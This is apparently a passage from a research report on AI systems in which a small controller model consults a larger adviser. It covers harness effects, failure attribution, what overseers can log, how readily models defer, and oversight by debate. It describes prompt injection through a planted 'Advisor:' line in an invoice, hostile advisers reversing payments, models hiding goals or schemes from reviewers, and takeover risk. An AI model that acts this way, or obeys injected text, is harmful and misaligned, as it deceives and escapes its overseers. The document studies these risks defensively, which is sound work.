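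*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) first proposed this method for the modules of language-model agents. The method needs a score for every combination of parts, so each additional part doubles the number of tests. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold components around an 8-billion-parameter model. On questions that require several facts, tool use had a value of 0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029, so adding a planning step lowered accuracy on average. On 100 mathematics problems, the best three components together reached 43 per cent, while all five reached 24 per cent.

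### How much the scaffold changes

The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, affects the score even when it makes no decisions about the task. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They split each average score into

*y* = *μ* + *α*(model) + *β*(scaffold) + *γ*(model, scaffold) + *ε*,

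where *μ* is the overall average, *α* and *β* are the separate effects of the model and the scaffold, *γ* is the effect of that particular pairing and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs. The model accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 12, the pairing for 12 and repeated runs for 18.

Other estimates differ widely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the gap in scores between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. On a public leaderboard for software repairs, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median spread of 15.6 points when the same model is used with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points when the same scaffold is used with different models. The leaderboard figures are weaker evidence about cause, because teams that build better scaffolds may also put more work into everything else. Harbor's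 estimate, however, uses a single effect for each scaffold across all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and harms another can appear to make no difference.

*SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in two coding scaffolds and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another. Small tests can exaggerate these gaps, though. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, but the test had only 15 tasks, and chance variation in a single run was about half that.

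The open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 26 per cent of the browser tasks that Wang and colleagues used when it ran in Claude Code, 3 per cent in a second scaffold and none in the other three. A safety tester who tried only one of those three could have concluded that the model could not do the tasks. On the calculation and retrieval tasks, scaffolds usually differed more in how often a run produced any answer than in how good the answers were.

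### Tracing a failed run to its cause

Average scores do not show why a particular run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, once the rest of the run adjusted to it. The paper's dataset, Who&When, labels the responsible agent and step in each of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

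Three experts spent 84 hours on the labelling and were still unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. Language models did worse. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Models were better at naming the agent when they saw the whole log at once, but they were usually better at finding the step when they went through the log one step at a time.

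Newer models are much better at naming the agent responsible for a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 per cent of the longer logs in Who&When. No model they prompted found the right step in more than 39 per cent of those logs, or 52 per cent of the shorter ones. Part of the difficulty may be that models encode the right step internally but don't report it. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a small open model located the step in 48 per cent of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right in 14 per cent at best.

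The cause of a failure can also be hard to find because every step that uses a wrong figure looks faulty. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the failure and ask which repair would have stopped the error from spreading. This improved step accuracy by 3 to 4 points over the previous best method.

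More complete records make failures easier to trace. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system descriptions. Their main method identified the agent responsible in 66 per cent of cases and the step responsible in 30 per cent. When they hid the inputs and descriptions, step accuracy fell to 17 per cent. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

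The firm with the invoice desk would face the same problem if it paid a fraudster after the controller had asked only about the amount. The payment would have been prevented by a better question, or by a reply that mentioned the changed account without being asked. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the controller is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the error and missed it. Under this rule, the large model would be responsible if the firm had told it to check for fraud and had sent it the earlier invoices.

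*ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to share the blame for one failure, which fits this case better than blaming a single agent or step. Tracing a failure also depends on what records the firm has kept. In the advice arrangement, the firm's own computers hold every question and reply, but in a delegation arrangement with only a closing report, it may have no record of the step that went wrong.

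### Testing the composed system

Safety testers often want an upper limit on what a model can do, so if it fails at a dangerous task under favorable conditions, they treat the task as beyond it. Testing the controller alone doesn't give an upper limit for the whole system. Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 with basic tools, while a system directed by a trained version of it scored 37.1. Testing the large model alone gives a closer estimate, but that can also be too low. ToolOrchestra's trained controller beat GPT-5 with basic tools by 2 points, and Fugu-Ultra appears to have beaten its best worker by 4 or more points on some programming tests.

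Even if two systems have the same average score, they may solve different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Fugu-Ultra gained only 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but it may have answered many questions that its best worker missed and missed others that the worker answered. For a dangerous capability, a tester needs to know whether the system can do the specific task, which an average score does not show.

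Before release, a developer cannot test a large model with every controller that customers will build. The developer can try several, including one trained for the task, and report both the highest and the average result. GPT-5's score of 21.2 when directing other models shows that testing with a single badly matched controller could hide much of what the large model can do.

The firm that runs the invoice desk has an easier job, because it knows which controller, scaffold and large models it uses. It can test them together, with the tools and permissions they will have in practice, and measure how the system behaves as well as what it can do. It can then repeat the tests whenever a large model changes.

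## What the controller and the model tell each other, and who decides

The firm can find out how often it pays the wrong account by testing the whole invoice desk, but it has to examine what passes between the controller and the large model to find out which of them decides on a payment. Anthropic's advisor tool is a good example because Anthropic documents each step of the exchange.

### One call through the advisor tool

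In the advisor tool, the controller is the cheaper of the two models, and Anthropic calls it the executor. Both models must be Anthropic's, so the firm could not use the tool with the 8-billion-parameter controller it runs on its own computers. Suppose the firm switches to Claude Haiku 5.5 as the controller, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the adviser. Haiku has fetched the paper supplier's purchase order and last three invoices, and now calls the adviser.

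Haiku calls Opus by naming the tool and leaving the input empty. Opus would not see a question or any other text put there. Anthropic's server sends Opus the firm's instructions, the definitions of the available tools, every earlier turn and tool result, and whatever Haiku has written so far in the current turn. Opus receives this as quoted material, under separate instructions from Anthropic. It has no tools, so it cannot look up a fourth invoice. Anthropic describes the advice Opus writes as a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The server removes Opus's reasoning, which is usually more than half of its output, and passes only the advice to Haiku, which carries on with the task.

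Formally, the controller chooses only when to consult the larger model, but it also affects what that model sees, because it decides which documents to fetch beforehand. If Haiku never opened the earlier invoices, the transcript would contain only one bank account, and Opus would have nothing to compare it with. Haiku can also write a question into its own text, which the server forwards with everything else.

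Other people can also address the adviser through the transcript. Anthropic found that the adviser follows instructions much more reliably when the instructions address it directly, and that a line in the user's message beginning "Advisor:" worked best. An invoice also enters the transcript, as a tool result, so a fraudster could try adding such a line to it.

### What each party can log

With some advisers, such as Claude Opus 4.8, the firm's software receives the advice as readable text. With the newest Opus model, it receives the advice as an encrypted block that the firm cannot read. The software must store the block and send it back unchanged with the next request. The server then decrypts it and puts the advice into the controller's prompt.

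Anthropic also sells a version in which it hosts the agent loop itself. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each consultation in this version runs as a separate thread, and the advice arrives as an event in the main thread. If Anthropic withholds the adviser's output, the customer receives only a placeholder, not even an encrypted copy. The table shows what the firm could keep in each case.

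| Item | Readable adviser | Encrypted adviser | Hosted agent, withheld advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of each consultation | yes | yes | yes |
| Conversation sent to the adviser | yes | yes | yes |
| The advice | yes | encrypted block only | placeholder only |
| The adviser's reasoning | no | no | no |
| What the controller did next | yes | yes | yes |

For the ordinary version, Anthropic states that it stores nothing on its servers after the response, except for what it calls Covered Models. When nothing is stored, the encrypted block in the firm's own records may be the only lasting copy of the advice. The hosted version keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. It has no setting to limit the number or length of consultations, but a customer can cap the session's total spending or interrupt a single consultation. Anthropic warns that its policy on showing a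 model's advice can change without a change to the programming interface, so a firm could lose the ability to read the advice without altering its own code. Some controllers work only with advisers whose advice Anthropic withholds.

Avilla (2026), in *Advisor*, published a complete run of the hosted version. Claude Sonnet 5, the controller, designed an interface for refunding payments, with instructions to consult Claude Opus 5, the adviser, before any decision that would be hard to reverse. The log shows one consultation, which cost 7 of the session's 21 cents, but it has only a placeholder for the advice, so the only account of what Opus advised comes from Sonnet. Sonnet listed its changes, including a server-side rule that refunds can never total more than the original payment, and wrote, "All of this reflects the advisor's review". If that is accurate, Opus determined the most important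 parts of a system that handles money without writing any of the design file.

### How authority moves to the adviser

Anthropic's recommended prompt for coding tasks includes the instruction "Give the advice serious weight" and allows the controller two grounds for departing from the advice. The controller may adapt if it tries a recommended step and the step fails, or if a primary source, such as the text of a file, contradicts a specific claim in the advice. Passing a test of its own is not enough, because the test may not check the problem the advice addresses. If the controller's evidence conflicts with the advice, the prompt instructs it to consult the adviser again before changing course.

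Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, which covers the coding application Claude Code, says that Claude "generally follows" the adviser's guidance. Anthropic also rejects any pair in which the adviser ranks below the controller, the model that acts. Because the controller's instructions favor the adviser's view, the adviser probably has effective authority over most of the decisions it sees, but the controller determines which ones it sees.

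A developer can partly control that choice with a sentence or two. Anthropic tested a reminder that appears when the controller has not consulted anyone in its first turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 then called the adviser at once in 98 per cent of attempts, and Sonnet models did so in 74 per cent. The reminder raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. The reminder can also prompt the call too early. On tasks where the first consultation normally came at turn 7 or later, it was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, possibly because the adviser had little to read.

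A stricter prompt requires the controller to consult the larger model before it first changes a file. A close variant of this prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on a coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its score on a test of 1,266 web-browsing questions by about 4 points.

In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash did the work, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it, and a small table, rather than either model, decided when to consult the adviser. The table covered 24 situations, defined by which of four stages the run had reached, whether the latest output was missing, clean or an error, and whether the adviser had already given advice. For each situation, the program learned from past runs whether consulting was worthwhile, counting a solved task as 1 and subtracting a small penalty for each consultation.

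| Who chose the moment | Consultations per task | Software repairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 18.0% |
| The system's own language model | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Random choice | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| The learned table | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro did all the work | n/a | 62.0% |

The random rule and the table used nearly the same amount of advice, so most of the 20-point difference comes from timing. When the language model chose the timing, it made few requests, and 77 per cent of them came in the last third of the run. The table's advantage over random timing was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 4.0 and 7.5 points, but an overseer can read all 24 entries in the table, which isn't possible with a language model's habit of asking for help.

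### Measuring influence

An overseer can measure the adviser's influence by repeating the earlier test, in which the firm replaced the large model's warning and reran the controller, over many cases and counting how often the action changes. Some actions will change anyway, because language models vary from run to run, so the overseer also reruns each case with the original advice. The adviser's influence is then

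*I* = *D*(replaced) − *D*(original),

where *D* is the share of cases in which the rerun ends in a different action from the first run. A value near 0 means that the replacement made no difference beyond chance.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The firm takes 200 invoices on which the controller consulted the adviser and reruns each one three times.

| Advice in the rerun | Payments that changed | *D* | *I* |
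|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4% | n/a |
| "No comment" | 58 | 29% | 25 points |
| Opposite of the original | 150 | 75% | 71 points |

Replacing the advice with neutral text shows how many payment decisions depended on it, and replacing it with the opposite advice shows how many a mistaken or hostile adviser could reverse. In roughly 90 cases, the controller would have made the same decision without any advice but reversed it when given the opposite advice. An overseer who tested only with neutral text would miss these cases.

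If the firm handled 1,000 invoices and the controller consulted on only those 200, the adviser could reverse about 14 per cent of all payments (0.2 × 71 per cent). To test how well the controller chooses when to consult, the firm could make it consult on a sample of the other 800.

The firm cannot edit encrypted advice, and Anthropic tells developers to return even readable advice unchanged. To run the test, the firm would have to write its own tool that sends the transcript to a large model and returns plain text. It could still compare runs with and without Anthropic's adviser.

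*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows why changes of plan after critical advice need to be compared with a baseline. In its system for in-car assistants, one model acts and three others review its next step. In 12 rounds, the reviewers proposed something different from the acting model's plan, and the acting model adopted part of their advice in two. Annotators who could not see the reviews judged that the acting model departed from its plan in 3 of those 12 rounds, but also in 30 of 75 comparable rounds in which the reviewers had only confirmed the plan. Counting only the changes after critical advice would have credited the reviewers with changes that were at least as common without it.

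The full system still solved 78 of 89 tasks, while the acting model alone solved 62. Since the acting model used so little of the advice, some of that gain may have another cause. Before each review, the model had to write down its next step, the facts supporting it and any open questions, which could have helped by itself. Each version also ran only once, so chance may have contributed.

### How readily models defer

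Following a better-informed adviser is often correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the controller thinks its own is right with probability *c*, and the adviser is right with probability *q*. If the adviser disagrees, the probability that the controller's answer is right becomes

*c*(1 − *q*) / [*c*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*)*q*].

With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, this is 0.63, and the controller should keep its answer. It should switch only when *q* is greater than *c*.

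Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared language models with this standard. Their main test asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, on 2,000 questions. They then showed Gemma an answer supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer on every question. Gemma gave disagreement much more weight than agreement, in a way that does not fit the formula. It also changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice. Across all kinds of advice, it did so 13.1 per cent of the time when the researchers displayed that choice and 32.5 per cent when they hid it.

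Newer models doing more realistic work also follow bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security hole. GPT-5, which had the correct solution and secret instructions either to help or to mislead, advised them at every step. Without advice, the models averaged between 67 and 74 per cent. Helpful advice raised scores by 20 points and misleading advice lowered them by 41.

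The models could often tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, misleading recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the adviser's proposals but trusted it too readily. The models' scores without advice did not predict how well they resisted misleading advice. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four to ten tasks of each kind.

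Several other experiments suggest that a small controller is especially likely to give way. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put twelve models under pressure from a unanimous group and found that each conformed most on the tasks models find hardest. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreeing to please from agreeing out of uncertainty, and reports that models do more of the latter when the other party seems to be an expert. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested older models and found that larger ones kept their own answers more often than smaller ones. In the advice arrangement, the controller is small, asks about cases it finds hard, and may be told that the adviser is stronger. However, most of this work used groups of peers or human users, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models.

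*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites evidence from earlier work that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more than peers who agreed on the right one helped them. If bad advice is more persuasive than good advice, deference matters more, because even an adviser that is usually right could do more harm than good.

Controllers also ignore good advice. In the software tests by Sowietzki and colleagues, this was the main cause of 58 per cent of the failures that remained when the learned table chose when advice was given. A language model assigned the causes, and human checks confirmed that the advice had been relevant and had reached the controller. The share of advice ignored was highest, at 36 to 40 per cent, just before the controller delivered its work. Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see may fit the same pattern, with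 advice having most effect before the controller has settled on a result. These figures come from failed runs, so they leave out cases in which the controller was right to ignore the adviser.

### When a weak model can check a strong one

The controller can check some advice without being able to produce it. If the adviser suggests a repair to a program, the controller can run the program's tests. If the adviser writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can verify every line. If the adviser points out that the bank account differs from the one on earlier invoices, the controller can compare the two account numbers. Each check is much easier than finding the answer and does not require trusting the adviser.

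The controller has no comparable way to check other advice, such as a judgment that a supplier seems trustworthy or a plan whose results will appear only months later. It is also hard to notice what an adviser has left out. Even a test covers only what its author thought of, which is why Anthropic's prompt tells the controller not to reject the adviser's advice just because a test passed. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, misleading advice lowered scores by 26 points in the coding tasks, where the models could read the code but not run it, compared with 50 points for the websites and 46 for the listings.

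Researchers in scalable oversight study how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Two standard set-ups are consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an answer before a weaker judge, and debate, in which two strong models argue against each other. Consultancy closely resembles the advice arrangement.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a consultant to a weaker judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies. Opus defended the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the other half. Sonnet picked the true statement 84.4 per cent of the time before consulting Opus and 76.6 per cent afterwards. An honest adviser would be right far more than half the time, so the experiment measures how easily the judge is swayed,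 not how much harm normal advice does.

Debate did not reliably help these judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about the size of the controller at the invoice desk, also lost accuracy, though those losses could have been due to chance.

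Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic could agree or object, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. One of the judges that improved, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic problems by itself.

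In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges also checked solutions less often. Before the critic joined, the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic present, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. The three judges that improved kept checking in at least 91 per cent of such verdicts. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a firm could use the same test to see whether its own controller checks the reasons it receives or only repeats them.

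Checking may also get harder as advisers improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled oversight as four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Judges in the debate game did better as their general ability rose, but Elasky and colleagues note that in all four games the overseer's success rate fell as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

### Refusing, asking again and calling a person

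A controller can be useful without matching its adviser if it can decline to act on advice it cannot confirm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for people who use a single model. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks. If the checks are independent and each lets a false claim through with probability at most *p*, a false claim passes *k* of them with probability at most *p*ᵏ. Three such checks that each miss one false claim in five would together miss fewer than one in a hundred. Three questions to the same adviser would not be independent checks, so this calculation would not apply to them.

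Robinson and colleagues built a scaffold that can reject the adviser's recommendation. It prompts the model separately for what the adviser recommends, a rating *v* between −1 and 1 of how good that action looks, and what the model would do without advice. The scaffold uses *v* to update *λ*, a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. When the adviser's choice differs from the model's own, the scaffold follows the adviser only if *λ* exceeds *τ*, the model's usual success rate on the task. This method recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice, while a simple warning in the prompt recovered 18.

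The scaffold lowered scores by 17 points when the advice was helpful, because it can refuse good recommendations. Its estimate *λ* starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 after one positive rating. If the model usually succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the program will follow the adviser's first recommendation only if *v* is above about 0.89, and many good recommendations will score lower than that.

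Asking again works best when the second opinion comes from a model with a different job. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second consultant on the programming problems still produced worse results than debate. A single message from a critic that looked for errors provided nearly all of debate's benefit, and further rounds of argument added little. At the invoice desk, the controller could therefore send the adviser's conclusion to another large model and ask for a specific reason it might be wrong, such as a line in an earlier invoice. The controller would still have to check that reason.

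Passing the matter to a person helps only if the controller recognises when to do it. When Sowietzki and colleagues left a language model in charge of consultations, it asked for help less than once per task, and a controller might call a clerk just as rarely. Confidence is an imperfect guide even for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges who had read a debate were right in 61.3 per cent of their answers overall and 75.0 per cent of those they gave with high confidence. Only 27.6 per cent of answers were given with high confidence, so a rule that accepted only those would pass most cases on to someone else.

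The person also needs more than the adviser's argument. In the same experiments, human judges who heard from a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent correct, which is no real change, while those who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6. A clerk who sees only the large model's opinion of the paper supplier's invoice may do little better than the controller. Phoning the supplier, using the number in the firm's own records, gives the clerk evidence that neither model had. The firm can require that call for every new bank account by limiting which payments the controller may make, so that these cases reach the clerk whether or not the controller has doubts.

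## Whether goals sit in the controller or in the model

An adviser whose text can reverse a payment has effective authority over it. How worrying that is depends on what the adviser tends to aim for. A goal here means a result that a system keeps working towards when its circumstances change. At the invoice desk, one goal is written explicitly in the payment rules. The two models may also have tendencies from their training that nobody wrote down, such as finishing a task even when the rules forbid the only way to finish it.

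AI safety researchers hold two main views about where such a system's goals sit. On the scaffold view, they are in the instructions, memory files and code around the large model, where people can read and change them. On the model view, the tendencies that matter are inside the large model, and the surrounding text works only as a request. If the scaffold view is right, editing the text should change the system's behavior, and swapping in another large model of similar ability should change it very little. If the model view is right, swapping the model should change the behavior more than editing the text does.

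### Goals in readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue for the scaffold view. They define a language agent as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each start from a written backstory. One resident, Sam Moore, wants to win a local election. The program records what he observes, then uses the language model to pick out the memories that matter and write a plan. Sam then spends the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

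The argument depends on the agent's goal being the one written in the text, and on the language model having enough common sense to interpret the text as people intended. If so, language agents avoid two problems that affect reinforcement learning. One is a reward that fails to capture the goal. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would receive the instruction in English, and GPT-4 could already distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

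The other problem is that an agent can learn a goal that fits its training environment but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. When there were many keys, it kept collecting ones it didn't need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because the model understands what keys are for. They add that people can predict such an agent's behavior from its written beliefs and desires, much as they predict each other's behavior without understanding neurons.

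They also estimate how much this matters. Their starting point is an earlier calculation by Joseph Carlsmith of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

The risk estimate multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems meet situations in which they seek power, that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which reduces the estimate from about 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent. With milder cuts, it is 1.9 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction depends on the readable text containing the system's goals. If a large model can pursue something else while writing acceptable plans, there is much less reason to cut the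 first or third probability.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" considers whether a future model, which it calls GPT-10, might develop goals of its own and work them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. The paper treats this as unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, or how the agent works. The model's parameters also stay fixed while the agent runs, so the model would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

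A critic objected that a capable model would work out its situation from the prompt. The reply was that the model would have to recognise the agent's prompts among those from hundreds of thousands of users, devise a scheme, and store it out of sight. The critic thought this was easier than it sounded. If a prompt lists several failed attempts, and each is the model's own first idea, a program is probably calling the model in a loop. The model also wouldn't need to store a scheme if each new prompt led it to the same one.

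Current products strengthen the critic's case. In Anthropic's advisor tool, the adviser receives the whole transcript, so it has direct evidence that its text will guide an agent.

### A small wrapper and an internal review

The wrapper proposal, which AI safety researchers discussed online, goes further by making a small AI system responsible for the goals. Its premise is that a model trained only to continue text cannot be safe by itself, because it has no means of determining which information it may share with whom. Such a model needs a good operator, which could be a smaller AI trained to act as people want. This wrapper would handle every interaction with the world and call the large model when it needed intelligence. Training a small system for good conduct should be easier than training one large, opaque system for both good conduct and intelligence.

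The proposal's author did not know how to train the wrapper, hoped the wrapper could get its knowledge of human values from the large model, and conceded that a goal-directed process inside the large model might take over the wrapper. Critics focused on actions whose effects are too complex for people to judge. They argued that a small wrapper would not understand those effects either, and that a wrapper that did would be a powerful AI with the same safety problem as the large model. A defender answered that the wrapper only has to work for systems slightly more capable than the best human researchers, and that those systems could then help with the next step.

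Today's controllers are a poor test of the idea because their rewards contain no term for harm. They may also defer to a large model when they should resist it.

Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed a check that relies on several copies of a language model rather than one small model's judgment. Before an agent acts on a plan, the scaffold sends the plan to a fresh copy with a scripted prompt, such as a request for the plan's worst possible side effect. Other copies estimate how likely that side effect is. The scaffold averages their estimates and can order a new plan or ask a person if the risk is too high. A harmful plan would therefore have to pass review by several copies that had no part in writing it. The check should also take little extra effort to adopt, because the same review would catch plans that simply don't work.

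Herd did not consider the review reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised. The reviewing copies share the planner's blind spots, and wording in a plan can sway them, such as a claim that the plan is very safe. Developers will be tempted to weaken a reviewer that rejects too many plans. An agent can also pass every review and still interpret its goals differently from the people who wrote them.

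One reader of the post added that a powerful model may have intuitions it cannot put into words, and that a review in language would miss any harmful tendency among them. The same reader worried that someone could steal the underlying model, particularly one without ethical post-training, and build a harmful agent around it. Herd agreed with most of this, but thought that nearly every limitation applied to any advanced AI that people were likely to build first. Another reader compared training a safe language model to finding good people for a government, and designing a safe agent to writing its constitution. The comparison suggests why both are necessary, since a constitution limits officials but relies on some of them to enforce it.

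### A large model that only predicts

The wrapper proposal assumes that the large model has no aims that could defeat the wrapper. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the most favorable case, a large model that is a pure predictor. Such a model has an internal picture of the world and outputs only what it expects some source of data, which the paper calls a camera, to show. For a language model, the camera is the entire process by which events lead to text on the internet and some of that text reaches a training set. The model treats a prompt as evidence that the camera has shown certain words, infers what kind of world would produce them, and continues the text accordingly.

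A pure predictor might be safe to query because each output is its best prediction at that point. It would not choose an early word to make later words easier to predict, or take over computers to improve its accuracy. Its objective does not depend on what anyone does with the answer.

It is harder to get useful work out of a model that only predicts text. A user can specify what a document looks like, but not whether it is true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote in the introduction that the report would present a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at the problem or only a prediction of how such a report would begin.

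The main danger they identify is that the predictor may predict the output of another AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. Text, too, is increasingly likely to come from a machine. GPT-3.5 ended one sample article about the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

Bayes' rule shows how a demanding request makes the problem worse. Let *a* be the share of documents of some kind that AI systems write, *s* the share of AI documents that are as good as the prompt requires, and *h* the share of human documents that are. The probability that a document of that quality came from an AI is

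*as* / [*as* + (1 − *a*)*h*].

Suppose *a* is 1 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent. If 1 human document in 100 is good enough, the probability that the predictor imitates an AI is 34 per cent. If only 1 in 1,000 is good enough, the probability rises to 83 per cent. The better the work a user asks for, the more likely the predictor is to imitate an AI, and that AI might have harmful aims.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor imitating a hostile superintelligence can be dangerous even if it is not very capable, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like one. The training data need not contain such an AI, as long as the predictor can represent the possibility of one. To reduce the risk, they propose writing prompts that describe people doing the work in a world without advanced AI. The risk is small at the invoice desk, because human clerks write good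 advice about invoices every day. It grows when a controller prompts the predictor for work that no human could produce.

### Whether a planner could hide inside the predictor

A developer also needs some reason to think that training on text produces a predictor, rather than an agent that predicts well in order to avoid correction. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, a later part of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues argue from simplicity. Any network that predicts text well needs detailed knowledge of the world. Given that knowledge, the aim of predicting the next token takes very little extra to specify, so a network with some other simple aim has no great advantage. An aim such as satisfying human preferences takes far more to specify, because the network has to locate those preferences within its knowledge. A predictor also has to specify which "camera", or source of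 observations, it is predicting, which narrows the difference. Even so, they consider prediction the easiest useful aim to train.

Cohen and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about models that imitate people in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training makes imitations better.

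Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they trace to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to. The component that decides this has the goal of predicting accurately, and controlling humanity's resources would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component would first need a model of how its choices affect the outside world. Throughout training, its choices have only affected the computation that produces the next prediction. A model that covers only those effects is simpler than one that includes the outside world, and it fits everything that has happened so far. The component would therefore have no reason to expect that it could gain power, or to look for ways to do so.

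Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, also doubts that a world model would develop a hidden planner. Programmers who build a world model as one part of an agent design its training to search for good models of the world, and that search would be a very inefficient way to reinvent the planner they have already built alongside it. Byrnes thinks the central danger is that the agent's planner will use the world model to find a harmful plan and carry it out. In a composed system, the planner would be the controller. His view therefore places the goals in the controller, as the wrapper proposal does, but he does not find this reassuring. A planner can also go wrong by trusting mistaken predictions.

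Another researcher suggested to Byrnes that a simple value function, the component that rates plans, might learn to copy the world model's estimates of how good those plans are. Any goals represented in the world model would then steer the agent. Byrnes disagreed, because past rewards would still determine what the value function favors. The suggestion is still useful for composed systems, because a controller that copies the larger model's judgments replaces its own in much the same way.

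### Tool AI and Scientist AI

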